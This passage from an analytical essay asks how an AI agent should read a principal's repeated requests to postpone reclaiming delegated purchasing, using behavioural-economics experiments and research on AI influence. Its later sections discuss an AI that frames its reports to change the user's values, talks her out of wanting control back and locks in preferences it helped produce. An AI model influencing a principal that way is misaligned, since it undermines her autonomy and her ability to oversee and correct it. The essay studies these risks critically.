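More recent evidence points towards inertia. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied ten American subscription services using records from a payment card network. Doing nothing normally renews a subscription, but when a bank replaces a card, the subscription usually ends unless the subscriber enters the new details. About 2 percent of the original subscribers dropped out in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 percent a month around a card replacement. Many of those who left around a replacement had evidently been paying for something they no longer wanted enough to renew.

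Einav and colleagues fitted two models to these figures. In one, subscribers notice their subscription only in some months (about 18 percent, on average across the services). In the other, they always notice but find changing anything a nuisance. Both models fit well, and the data can't separate them, though Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more. Neither model includes present bias, so subscribers can make months of unwanted payments without it.

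Ana's seven requests are more deliberate than letting an unnoticed subscription renew. She has to write to the AI, so she hasn't forgotten the date. If the agreement let the AI carry on whenever it heard nothing from her, seven months of silence would be very weak evidence of what she wanted. But a request can become a habit. If she only has to reply "same again" to a monthly message, she may remember the date without ever thinking about whether to keep it. The AI's records should therefore distinguish months in which she asked for more time from months in which she let the arrangement run on, and note what she had to do in each.

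### What a series can still reveal

The number of times Ana asks to postpone is a poor guide to whether she is showing present bias or has changed her preference, but repeated requests let the AI compare what she said each time with what happened next.

If she is waiting for a quiet month, she should give much the same reason each time and be able to say in advance what a quiet month would look like. That explanation fits less well if she gives a new reason every month, always one that will be gone by the next. She may have had a run of bad luck, but the AI can check how her earlier predictions turned out. If the next month was never as easy as she expected, her forecasts were wrong, and the AI can show her the record. If it was as easy as she expected and she still asked for more time, a mistaken forecast of the effort doesn't explain the delay.

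So the most informative event in the series is a quiet month in which she doesn't take purchasing back. In the earlier example, time-consistent Ana would take it back in month 6 if that month were quiet, because resuming would then be worth 14 and waiting about 10. Naive Ana with a β of 0.4 would wait, because resuming would be worth 0.4 × 18 − 4 = 3.2 to her and waiting about 4. She could also wait because she has permanently lost interest in purchasing, so the AI would still need to ask her about distant dates. If she does resume in a quiet month, she may still have a milder bias, like the Ana with a β of 0.6.

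It also helps to know whether Ana ever asks to move the date earlier. Suppose that at month 6 she gets an extension to month 9, and in month 8 she writes that things have calmed down and she would like to start now. If the effort never varied, neither present bias nor a settled dislike of purchasing would give her a reason to do this. Her message therefore suggests that her circumstances affect her timing. It doesn't prove that β is 1, since the Ana with a β of 0.6 would also start in a quiet month 8. If extensions last only one month, though, she has hardly any chance to come back early, so the absence of such messages means little.

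Reminders can help detect forgetting. If the AI sends Ana her original plan a week before the date and she then takes back control, she had probably forgotten it. *Forgetting and Heterogeneity in Task Delay* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2016) examined 6.6 million parking tickets in New York and found that forgetting played a major part in late responses. The city's letters worked mostly as reminders, and their content mattered little.

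If a reminder has no effect, the conclusion is less clear. In a later paper on the same city, *Reminders Work, but for Whom?*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2022) found that people responded strongly to the letters overall, but those least likely to deal with a ticket responded least. These people ran up significant late penalties and came disproportionately from disadvantaged groups, so some of them may have remembered the ticket but lacked the money to pay it. They did, however, respond strongly to incentives.

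## Offers that price delay or bind the next date

Time-consistent explanations can fit almost any record of changed plans, because Ana's choices don't show how strongly she prefers one date to another. If she names a price for a month's delay, far fewer of these explanations fit.

Strack and Taubinsky, who proved that choices between dates can establish little, also show when prices can establish more. The person has to pay with something whose value to her is the same when she names a price in advance as when she names one on the day, such as money she will hand over much later. If she is time-consistent, her advance price must then equal the average of her prices on the day.

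### What Ana would pay

Let Ana pay with a bill that falls due in three years, measured in the same units as her effort. Each offer is a choice between two firm dates, and she will resume without fail on the one she gets. (If she could ask for yet another month, her price would also depend on whether she expected to.)

At month 0, she expects the job to take 10 units of effort whether she does it in month 6 or month 7. Resuming at month 6 is worth 8 and resuming at month 7 is worth 7, so she would pay 1 to keep month 6. This holds for any β because the payment and the job are both still in the future.

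By month 6, she knows whether that month's job will take 14 units or 6, which were equally likely beforehand. She still expects the job to take 10 units in month 7.

| Effort in month 6 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Pays 3 to postpone | Pays 17 to postpone |
| 6 | Pays 5 to keep the date | Pays 1 to postpone |
| Average | Pays 1 to keep the date | Pays 9 to postpone |

Time-consistent Ana's average matches her earlier price. The 17 comes from present-biased Ana, whose β is 0.5. Resuming in the hard month is worth 9 − 14 = −5 to her and waiting is worth 3.5, a gap of 8.5. She counts a distant bill at only half its amount today, so she would accept a bill of up to 17 to wait.

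The principals who chose month 6 in case a large contract came up for renewal pass this test too. In advance, they would pay 0.2 to keep the date. On the day, 80 percent of them would pay 1 to postpone and 20 percent would pay 5 to keep it, so the average is still 0.2 for keeping it. Their requests alone looked like present bias, but the matching prices show that it was not.

Prices can also prove time inconsistency when choices alone can't. Strack and Taubinsky imagine a version of the snack study in which someone would pay $1 in advance to get the healthy snack. On the day, there is an 80 percent chance that she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack and a 20 percent chance that she would pay $5 to get the healthy one. The average amount she would pay for the healthy snack has dropped from $1 to 20 cents, so she can't be time-consistent.

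Pricing the work is a simpler way to estimate β itself than pricing the date. Leaving aside the benefits of control, Ana would say at month 0 that she needs 10 units of money, paid later, to make up for doing the job in month 6. On the day, with a β of 0.5, she would ask for 28 if the month is hard and 12 if it is easy. The average is 20, and 10 divided by 20 gives her β. A single answer could mislead badly, because 28 alone gives a β of 0.36 and 12 alone gives 0.83. Averaging those two estimates gives about 0.6, which is also wrong, so the AI would have to average the prices before dividing.

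### Pricing a distant pair of dates

An unforeseen change in values can also break the equality. Suppose Ana has no present bias, but such a change has moved v to −0.5. She would pay 4.5 to postpone in a hard month and 3.5 to keep the date in an easy one. On average, she would pay 0.5 to postpone, though at month 0 she said she would pay 1 to keep the date.

The AI can separate the two causes by also asking Ana, at month 6, to price a choice between months 12 and 13. If she is present-biased, she still pays 1 to keep the date at month 12, because both dates are in the future. If her values have changed, she pays 0.5 to move it to month 13.

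| Cause | Month 6 or 7, priced at month 0 | Now or month 7, average price at month 6 | Month 12 or 13, priced at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary circumstances only | 1 to keep | 1 to keep | 1 to keep |
| Present bias (β = 0.5) | 1 to keep | 9 to postpone | 1 to keep |
| Mistaken forecast (she expects c = 8 from month 7) | 1 to keep | 1 to postpone | 1 to keep |
| Unforeseen changed values (v = −0.5) | 1 to keep | 0.5 to postpone | 0.5 to postpone |
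| Present bias and changed values together | 1 to keep | 10.5 to postpone | 0.5 to postpone |

In the last row, Ana has both changed values and present bias. A plain choice between two distant dates would reveal only the change in her values. With prices, the distant pair gives the new v directly, and the difference between the near and distant prices measures the extra weight she puts on today's effort. That difference is 10, the same as for the Ana who has only present bias.

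A mistaken forecast produces the same pattern as present bias, but on a smaller scale. The AI can ask her how much effort she expects next month. If she says 8 when this month's average is 10, her forecast explains 2 units of the change in her price, and any further change needs another explanation.

Lasting information is a harder problem. If some principals learn that the AI buys better than they expected and others learn that it buys worse, the surprises cancel in the average price. But if they all use the same AI, they may all be surprised in the same direction, which would move the average even though each of them is time-consistent. Their prices would then look like those of people whose values had changed.

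### Experiments with unpleasant work

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, used prices of this kind. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on future dates, and the pay always came later. At the same wage, they chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, and Augenblick and Rabin estimate β at 0.83.

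On that estimate, people want about 20 percent more pay for an extra task now than for the same task later. If Ana had a β of 0.83, she would say at month 0 that she would pay 1 to keep the date, but at month 6 she would on average pay about 1 to postpone it.

Participants also predicted what they would choose when the work was immediate. Augenblick and Rabin compared these predictions with actual choices and estimate that people understood no more than 24 percent of their own present bias. Someone with a β of 0.83 would therefore expect it to be about 0.96 or higher, close to the 1 that a fully naive person would expect.

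They also found projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present feelings will last, which matters for when the AI should ask. Participants who chose just after finishing a batch of tasks wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks than those who chose just before. If Ana names one price on a quiet morning and the other after an afternoon on the phone to suppliers, projection bias may explain some of the difference.

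A weakness of this design is that the pay always came after the work, so the researchers had to assume that people are as biased about money as about effort, and equally aware of both biases. A recent online experiment did not need that assumption. It ran over three consecutive days, with all the pay on the third. Participants chose how many jobs to do for between 1 and 9 pence each, and each additional job required more transcription than the last, so thirteen jobs meant transcribing 91 short texts. On the first two days, work could be immediate or delayed, but money was always delayed until the third day, when it was practically immediate. The researchers could therefore see how people responded to the timing of work and of money.

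The 80 participants in the main analysis chose 14 percent more transcription for a future day than for the same day. Moving the pay closer changed their choices by about 1 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for effort and from 0.93 to 1.09 for money.

This is encouraging for the pricing method, which uses money to measure attitudes to effort. The method works best if people treat money much the same whenever they think about it.

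These participants predicted their own bias somewhat better than Augenblick and Rabin's did. They expected their β for effort to be between 0.80 and 0.88, though the gap between expected and actual bias wasn't statistically significant. Predicting one's mood a day ahead is presumably easier than predicting it a week ahead, and Ana has to do it six months ahead. The sample was also selective. Of the 108 people who answered everything, the researchers dropped seven who gave the same answers on every screen, and then those whose choices most often broke basic rules, such as agreeing to more work for less pay. Participants also varied a lot. About two thirds had an estimated β for effort below 1, and the rest showed no present bias or leaned the other way.

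### Offers to bind the next date

A commitment offer is an offer to make the next handback date hard or expensive to move. The AI might offer to stop placing orders at month 6 whatever Ana says then, or to charge her if she asks for more time. Making such an offer takes less work than offering a series of prices, and it looks like a good test of whether she distrusts her future self.

*Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) explains why economists have relied on this kind of evidence. If a person abandons a plan that nobody recorded, her actions alone don't show that she was inconsistent. Researchers therefore look for a "smoking gun", such as a person paying to restrict her own later choices, which she would have no reason to do if she expected to choose well.

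When the job always takes 10 units, sophisticated Ana, with β at 0.5, knows at month 0 that she will never resume if she stays free, so she will get nothing from the handback. If the AI binds her to month 6, she gets a net 8, so at month 0 she would accept a distant fee of up to 8 for being bound. Naive Ana expects to resume at month 6 anyway, so the offer is worth nothing to her. She will turn it down if it comes with even a small fee or an awkward form, although she needs it just as much.

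She might well recommend it to a friend. In another experiment with paid tasks, participants estimated other people's β at about 0.87, close to the true value, and their own at slightly above 1.

Uncertainty about the effort gives people of every type a reason to refuse a binding date. Suppose again that month 6 will take 14 units of effort or 6, and that Ana may move the date once, to month 7. If she is time-consistent and free to choose, she resumes in month 6 if it is easy, which is worth 12, and waits if it is hard, which is worth 7, for an average of 9.5. If she is bound to month 6, the average is 8, so being bound would lower her average by 1.5. Naive Ana expects to choose in the same way, so she would expect the same loss.

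A sophisticated Ana with a mild bias would also refuse to be bound. If her β is above about 0.55, she still resumes in an easy month, so she does better by staying free. With β at 0.5, she would wait in either kind of month and get only 7, so she accepts, but being bound is now worth just 1 to her. If the effort varied a little more, between 16 and 4 units, she would resume in an easy month even with β at 0.5, and would therefore refuse.

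The AI therefore learns very little if Ana refuses. She may be time-consistent, naive, or sophisticated and sensibly keeping her options open. An offer with exceptions, such as the grounds for extending that she wrote down at month 0, avoids some of this ambiguity because it binds her only in months when she would have no good reason to wait.

### What people do with commitment offers

Acceptance ought to be more informative, since in theory only someone who expects to choose badly would want to be bound. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so its only attraction is that it gives a person a reason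 to go.

When the target was 8 visits, 64 percent of people chose the conditional payment, compared with 49 percent for 12 visits and 32 percent for 16. The payment also changed behaviour, as people randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition went 3.5 more times. From these results, many people seem to have been aware that they had a self-control problem.

But Carrera and colleagues also offered people $80 on condition that they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Hardly any gym members need help going less often, yet between 27 and 34 percent accepted. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. They found that neither confusion between the two contracts nor inattention explained this. They argue that people make large random errors when judging the value of unfamiliar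 contracts, so some accept contracts they would reject if they saw the value more clearly. Others may accept because they feel the researchers want them to.

Some participants first saw their own past attendance and read that members of the gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made them more aware of their present bias (their average expected β fell from 0.86 to 0.78) but less likely to accept the contracts for more visits, which goes against the simple theory even more directly. The likely reason is that someone who sees her weakness more clearly also sees that she may miss the target and lose the $80.

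Carrera and colleagues measured awareness in a second way, similar to Strack and Taubinsky's prices. A member who expects to make 8 visits should value each extra dollar of reward per visit at about $8. If she values it at more, she must also value the additional visits that the reward would get her to make. On average, participants valued getting themselves to go at between $1.78 and $3.00 a visit. This measure rose when people learned about their past attendance, as a measure of awareness should, but it was unrelated to whether they accepted the contracts.

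From people's responses to the rewards, Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55, against an expected β of 0.84. Acceptance was largely unrelated to either. (An earlier experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger did find that people who wanted commitment tended to have a lower β, so acceptance may carry some information in other settings.)

The contracts also left the people who accepted them worse off, by an estimated average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 for the three targets. Some missed the target and lost the money. Others put off going in the first weeks, then crammed in visits at the end to avoid the loss.

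A person who chooses her own penalty can make things worse by choosing one that is too small. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment with low-income people, clients opened a savings account and set both their savings plan and the penalty for defaulting. The average effect on savings was large, but 55 percent defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they had chosen were too low to work.

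Ana could easily do the same. Suppose β is 0.5, she expects it to be 0.84, and the job always takes 10 units. She expects that she would pay at most 0.9 to escape the job at month 6, so a penalty of 1 on the distant bill looks like enough to hold her to the date. In fact she would pay up to 9, so when month 6 comes she accepts the penalty and postpones anyway, losing money as well as a month.

If the AI uses acceptance as evidence, it could borrow the gym study's check and sometimes offer to bind Ana in the opposite direction, for example by promising not to return purchasing before month 8. If she accepts that too, her willingness to be bound to month 6 is probably better evidence of how she responds to offers than of her self-control.

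### Using such offers with one principal

The pricing result concerns averages, but Ana has only one handback to observe. Strack and Taubinsky note that real studies have at most several observations of how a person revises her choices. Researchers usually get around this by treating everyone who made the same first choice as alike. An AI provider with many customers could do that too, but it would learn only about the average customer, and Ana might be one of the third or so who show no present bias.

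Conditional prices would help. At month 0, the AI could ask what Ana would pay to postpone if month 6 turned out to take 14 units. She would say 3, whatever her β. If month 6 does take 14 and she now offers 17, the gap gives the AI some evidence about present bias from a single case. But someone has to be able to confirm the 14, and if Ana is present-biased, she has good reason to describe the month as hard.

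The stakes cause a different problem, because Strack and Taubinsky's method needs money to be worth the same to the person on both occasions. That is plausible for small sums and dates close together. In the online experiment, participants earned about 35 pence a day for the tasks they had chosen. Ana's decision concerns a whole department, and her firm could lose a major customer within six months. A bill due in three years would then worry her more than it did before, and she would offer less for everything, including delay.

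One answer is to ask for the advance price a week or two before the handback date, when the effort is still in the future but less can change. Another is to price a small piece of the job, such as rereading one supplier's contract today or next week. The sums would be small, and the AI could repeat the exercise many times. But Ana might be happy to read one contract and still dread the whole handover.

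Ana can name any price if she won't have to pay it, so the offers need real consequences. In a standard method, she states the most she would pay to postpone, and the AI then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she pays it and postpones. Otherwise, she resumes control. She does best by stating her true maximum, because her figure affects only whether she gets the extension, not how much she pays for it. But few owners would let a random number decide who buys their steel. And if the money goes to the company that runs the AI, the company has a conflict of interest, because it profits from every postponement and is also supposed to judge whether she should postpone.

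The random draw may also reduce the present bias it is meant to measure. In one experiment, workers divided half an hour or more of tasks between two weeks, and they showed more present bias when the immediate consequence of their choice was certain. If Ana thinks her answer will probably not take effect, she may answer more patiently than she would act.

Finally, Ana may realise that a high price for delay makes the AI less willing to grant it, which gives her a reason to quote a low one. She may also repeat her earlier figure to look consistent. To avoid this, the researchers in the online experiment didn't remind participants of their predictions before the real choices. They also kept the reward for an accurate prediction to 20 pence so that nobody would use it to force themselves to work. Hiding the purpose of the questions from Ana would avoid some of these distortions, but the AI works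 for her, and she could reasonably object to being tested in secret.

Present bias was easier to detect in the experiments because their participants gained nothing by appearing patient. But Ana wants an extension, and by the second or third handback date she will know which answers tend to get her one.

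## When delegation or the AI has changed what the person wants

The AI has tried to work out what Ana wants, but it may also have changed what she wants by doing her job for six months and writing to her about it. She could sincerely ask it to keep control for longer, give the same answer about distant dates, and still want something she wouldn't have wanted if she had kept doing the purchasing herself.

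Delegation can lead to a request in at least three ways, and each resembles one or more of the five causes:

| Route | Effect | What the request looks like | What could reveal the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana loses skill | c rises | A temporary circumstance if she blames a busy month, or lasting information if she says the job has become harder | The same unaided task at month 0 and month 6 |
| The AI's service is good | v falls | Lasting information, or changed values if she simply likes being free of the work | Comparison with principals who kept partial control |
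| The AI's framing changes what she cares about | v falls | Changed values | Logs of what the AI told her before the request |

The earlier tests, which use prices and questions about distant dates, might show that v has fallen from 1 to −0.5, but they don't show which of these routes lowered it. To find that out, we need evidence about the six months themselves.

### Lost skill

Suppose Ana gets rusty while the AI does the buying, so taking it back requires 13 units of effort at month 6 and one more unit each month after that. Resuming is then worth 18 − 13 = 5 at month 6, 3 at month 7 and 1 at month 8. From month 9 it isn't worthwhile even for a time-consistent Ana, though it would have been until month 13 if the effort had stayed at 10.

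Being out of practice is therefore a poor reason for a short extension, because she will be more out of practice next month. But being rusty doesn't make naive Ana act sooner. With β at 0.5, she makes two requests and gives up at month 8. Her record therefore shows fewer requests than the seven she made when the effort was steady, even though she loses purchasing sooner.

A fair amount of evidence now indicates that AI assistance can weaken unaided performance, though most of it concerns people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the main trials. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. A plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but its users then scored 17 percent lower than the control group in an exam without AI. A version that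 gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 percent and left no detectable deficit in the exam. Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz. In trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that people did worse without AI after using it, mainly those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

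Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. In their trial of 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. But the participants who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Fan thinks the results may depend on how much of the thinking the person still does, but notes that no trial has randomised this. Ana does none of the thinking about purchasing, a more extreme arrangement than any of these.

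Ana is also an experienced buyer, and how fast she forgets what she already knows is different from how well a student learns. The trials are more relevant to the suppliers that the AI took on after month 0, because Ana never learned about them. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that she might remember little about them even if she had looked over the orders. Immediately after a programming session, 85 percent of the 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 percent of the 29 who had used it. At a later quiz, 41 percent of the AI users could not recall any line.

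Expertise may offer some protection against the effects of relying on AI on skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns that suggested reliance on AI were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users who had appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. The study is observational, and the exception may arise because strong programmers use AI differently.

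A skill check for Ana could follow the design of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help averaged 3.42 correct items a minute and those who hadn't averaged 3.86, though slower solvers may have been more likely to ask. People's speed with AI also overstated how well they did without it afterwards, so we would learn little about Ana's own skill from a check that lets her use the AI. She could instead do a timed test alone, choosing a steel supplier from three quotes at month 0 and from three new quotes at month 6. If she is as quick and as accurate as before, lost skill probably doesn't explain her request.

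Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count the loss as harmful only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Ana may never want to choose a steel supplier again, but she needs some skill at buying to tell whether the AI chooses well.

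### Good service and growing trust

If six months of invoices show that the AI buys better than Ana did, her v has fallen because of lasting information, and her request is not suspicious. But v depends on the gap between her buying and the AI's, so it also falls if she gets worse at buying. She may also come to trust the AI without looking at the invoices, just because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

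Data on programmers show trust growing with use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and AI agents, including Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code work without approving individual steps in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

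Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. If so, they have learned something about when they need to step in, which is close to lasting information. But people who dislike the agent presumably stop using it long before their 750th session, so some of the increase may come from those users dropping out.

Approval can also become a habit. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, a figure that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites as a sign of this. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users were careless. Anthropic was also defending its decision to make less manual review the default.

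Other studies suggest that habit or fatigue may play a part. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that how closely they checked an agent depended partly on trust and time pressure. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring their agents more demanding were more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand. Yet when researchers asked developers about granting more autonomy, 59 percent of the answers were requests for agents whose actions they could limit, observe or reverse. Ana's arrangement, however, becomes harder to reverse each month as she gets more out of practice.

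Knowing what Ana looked at would help tell earned trust from habit. If she opened the invoices each month and queried a few, her good opinion of the AI reflects its work. If she last opened one in month 2, her opinion mostly reflects four months in which she heard of no problems.

### What the AI told her

Suppose the AI sends Ana a monthly report on how many hours she has saved, how many contracts are live and how well the second site is doing. The figures are all correct, but in one report the AI calls purchasing "the part of the business that used to hold you back". By month 6 Ana thinks of herself as someone who opens sites rather than someone who haggles over steel, and she says so when she asks the AI to keep control for longer.

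Her values may well have changed, and the change could be genuine by the usual criteria. But the AI may have done much to cause it, without anyone intending this. Perhaps it wrote that kind of report because customers rated such reports highly.

User ratings are a poor safeguard here. Sharma and colleagues studied consumers' conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for three risks. The AI might distort a person's beliefs, the person might hand their value judgements over to it, or the person might let it take actions that ought to express their own values. Each risk was severe in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The study also looked at a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated. In that sample, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any kind got a higher share of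 positive ratings than average.

Some people regretted sending a message the AI had drafted and wrote that "it wasn't me". Conversations in which the AI had actually led someone to act or judge against their own values were rated well below average. But conversations in which someone had come to believe something false and acted on it were still rated above average, probably because the person hadn't noticed.

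The study covers only regret that people expressed in the same conversation. The researchers did not follow up weeks later, and they could not see how the same people would have rated a different reply. Moderate or severe risks were also much rarer in technical conversations (below 1 percent) than in those about relationships (about 8 percent), and purchasing is presumably more like the technical conversations. So we can't use the figures to estimate how often an AI's reports would change an owner's values. But they do suggest that Ana's satisfaction with the reports is no evidence that the reports didn't affect her judgement.

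A log would be better evidence. If the AI had been calling purchasing a distraction since month 2 and Ana first called it that in month 4, the AI's wording is a plausible source of her view. If she said it first and the AI repeated it, the influence is harder to trace, though the repetition may have made a passing complaint feel like a settled view. The log should also include what the AI left out, as far as anyone can reconstruct it. If the AI sent six reports about hours saved and none about dropping a supplier that Ana would have kept, she would get a one-sided picture even if every report were true.

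### Comparing principals who kept some control

A log shows only what came before Ana's change of mind, and she might have changed anyway. An AI provider with many customers could learn more by comparing those who handed over all their purchasing with those who kept one category, such as steel. Customers who kept some control probably liked purchasing more to begin with, so the provider would need to randomly assign the two arrangements among customers who were happy with either and agreed to random assignment.

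Suppose 60 out of 100 principals with full delegation ask for more time, compared with 35 out of 100 who kept control of one category. If keeping some control never makes anyone more likely to ask, about 25 of the 60 requests come from the extra delegation. But nobody could tell which 25, so Ana's request would only have about a 40 percent chance of being one of them.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the three routes, because someone who still buys steel keeps her skill, sees how well the AI does beside her and has her own experience to set against its reports. Testing skill in both groups would help isolate the first route. To isolate the third, the provider could randomly send some customers reports containing only prices and orders. If those customers asked for extensions less often than customers who got the usual reports, the wording would explain the difference.

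### Reward functions that change with the person

Even if we knew exactly how the AI had affected Ana, we would still have to decide which of her preferences it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why this is difficult. Designers usually train an AI system to maximise one fixed reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the score is

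R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the situation, a is the AI's action and s′ is the situation that follows. The new element is θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change θ as well as the situation, so it can affect the standard by which the person will later judge it.

Carroll and colleagues open with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't clear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or her later instruction. Carroll and colleagues then suppose that its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her, so it soothes them, and Alice ends up truly satisfied with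 a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every state of mind the person could reach. Ana's case is like this. Say she gains 1 unit for each month she controls purchasing if she wants it back, and half a unit for each month she is free of it if she has lost interest. Over the last 18 months, if she wants purchasing back, resuming at month 6 is worth 18 − 10 = 8 to her and leaving it with the AI is worth 0. If she has lost interest, resuming is worth −10 and leaving it with the AI is worth 9.

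One possible objective is to follow Ana's preferences as they are at each moment. If she wants purchasing back and the AI returns it, the total is 8. If the AI can talk her out of wanting it by month 6, the total is 9, so an AI with this objective would do that. (This assumes that a unit means the same to an Ana who wants purchasing back as to one who doesn't.) How far ahead the AI plans can also matter. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that he doesn't want to see. Showing him the first scores −100 by his present preferences, but it changes him so that he would score each later one at 100. Influencing him therefore raises the total only if the AI plans at least three steps ahead. They prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile. But they also show that a short horizon doesn't always prevent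 influence, because some kinds, such as clickbait, raise the score immediately.

Another objective is to follow her initial preferences throughout. The AI then hands purchasing back, because Ana at month 0 values that at 8, and it gains nothing by changing her mind. But if she has lost interest for reasons unrelated to the AI, she gets −10 instead of 9 because the AI is following a wish she no longer has. The objective also depends on which preferences count as initial. If the provider updates the AI's record of her preferences at month 6, after six one-sided reports, the AI will then protect the preference that its own reports helped to produce. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

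An AI that follows someone's initial preferences can still have reason to influence them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

They compare eight objectives in all. The others include judging everything by the person's final preferences, by the preferences they would have had without the AI, or by one set of preferences the designers consider correct. Each of the eight either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI can hardly do anything useful. The most cautious allows the AI to act only in ways that the person would consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing, from every state of mind they could reach.

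For Ana, that rule depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means the AI stops buying at month 6, the AI can never grant an extension, because the first Ana would get 0 instead of 8. If it means the AI carries on buying, the AI can never give purchasing back, because the second Ana would get −10 instead of 9. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define, and it seems especially hard to define when an arrangement is already running.

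They use deliberately simple examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows every possible version of the person's preferences, which no real system does. Under that assumption the difficulty remains, so perfect information would not remove it. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

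### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from Carroll and colleagues' model and assume that AI systems will influence what people want. They propose five constraints on how an AI may serve a person's well-being. People have preferences at several levels, from passing wants to goals, identity and values, and the AI should not set these levels against each other. It should keep its influence within set bounds, avoid making the person's factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The person should also endorse the outcome afterwards.

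Ana's endorsement afterwards would not protect her by itself. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period, and if the AI had persuaded Ana to change her mind, she would endorse the result.

The bound on influence is meant to catch such cases. It compares what a person wants under the AI's policy with what they would have wanted under some baseline. Suppose Ana's v would have stayed at 1 without the AI's reports, but with them it falls by 0.25 a month, reaching −0.5 at month 6. The gaps for the six months are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, for a total of 5.25. Kanwal and Tran would limit both this total and the gap in any one month. They say the second limit controls the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, however slowly the gap developed. The total also keeps growing by 1.5 a month if Ana's v settles at −0.5, so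 a fixed limit would eventually rule out any lasting influence, even if it is good.

A more basic problem is that nobody can observe what Ana would have wanted if she had never read the reports. The randomised comparison of customers could estimate the reports' average effect, but not their effect on her. Kanwal and Tran present no experiments, and they leave open which baseline to use, how to measure the gap, and how large a gap to allow. For now, their proposal is more useful as a list of things to watch than as a test that an AI could apply to a request.

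The constraint on factual beliefs is probably the easiest to use. At month 6, someone could ask Ana how much effort the return will take and how the AI's prices compare with her old ones, then check her answers against the records. If her answers are less accurate than they were at month 0, and the errors all favour the AI, the reports deserve a closer look. But she could answer every question correctly and still have adopted the AI's view of what matters in a business.

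### Why the AI should not be the only judge

If the AI decides that Ana's request is genuine, it keeps control of her purchasing. It also holds most of the evidence, wrote some of it, and may have helped cause the request. This is a conflict of interest even if the AI doesn't want control, because its training can unintentionally make it favour extensions.

Sharma and colleagues tested one way this might happen. They used a preference model, a program that is trained to predict which replies people will prefer and is then used to train assistants. The model picked the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgement. Choosing replies this way didn't much change how often they did so. So this kind of training doesn't seem to strongly encourage an AI to take over users' judgement, but it can't be relied on to correct an AI that already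 does.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes a programming agent that adjusts its own authority, using the user's edits, corrections and approvals over time to decide how independently to work. This could spare users a lot of tedious settings, and they can still correct the agent. But if people approve nearly everything out of habit, the agent may mistake this habit for trust and ask them less often, which leaves them fewer chances to show that it was wrong.

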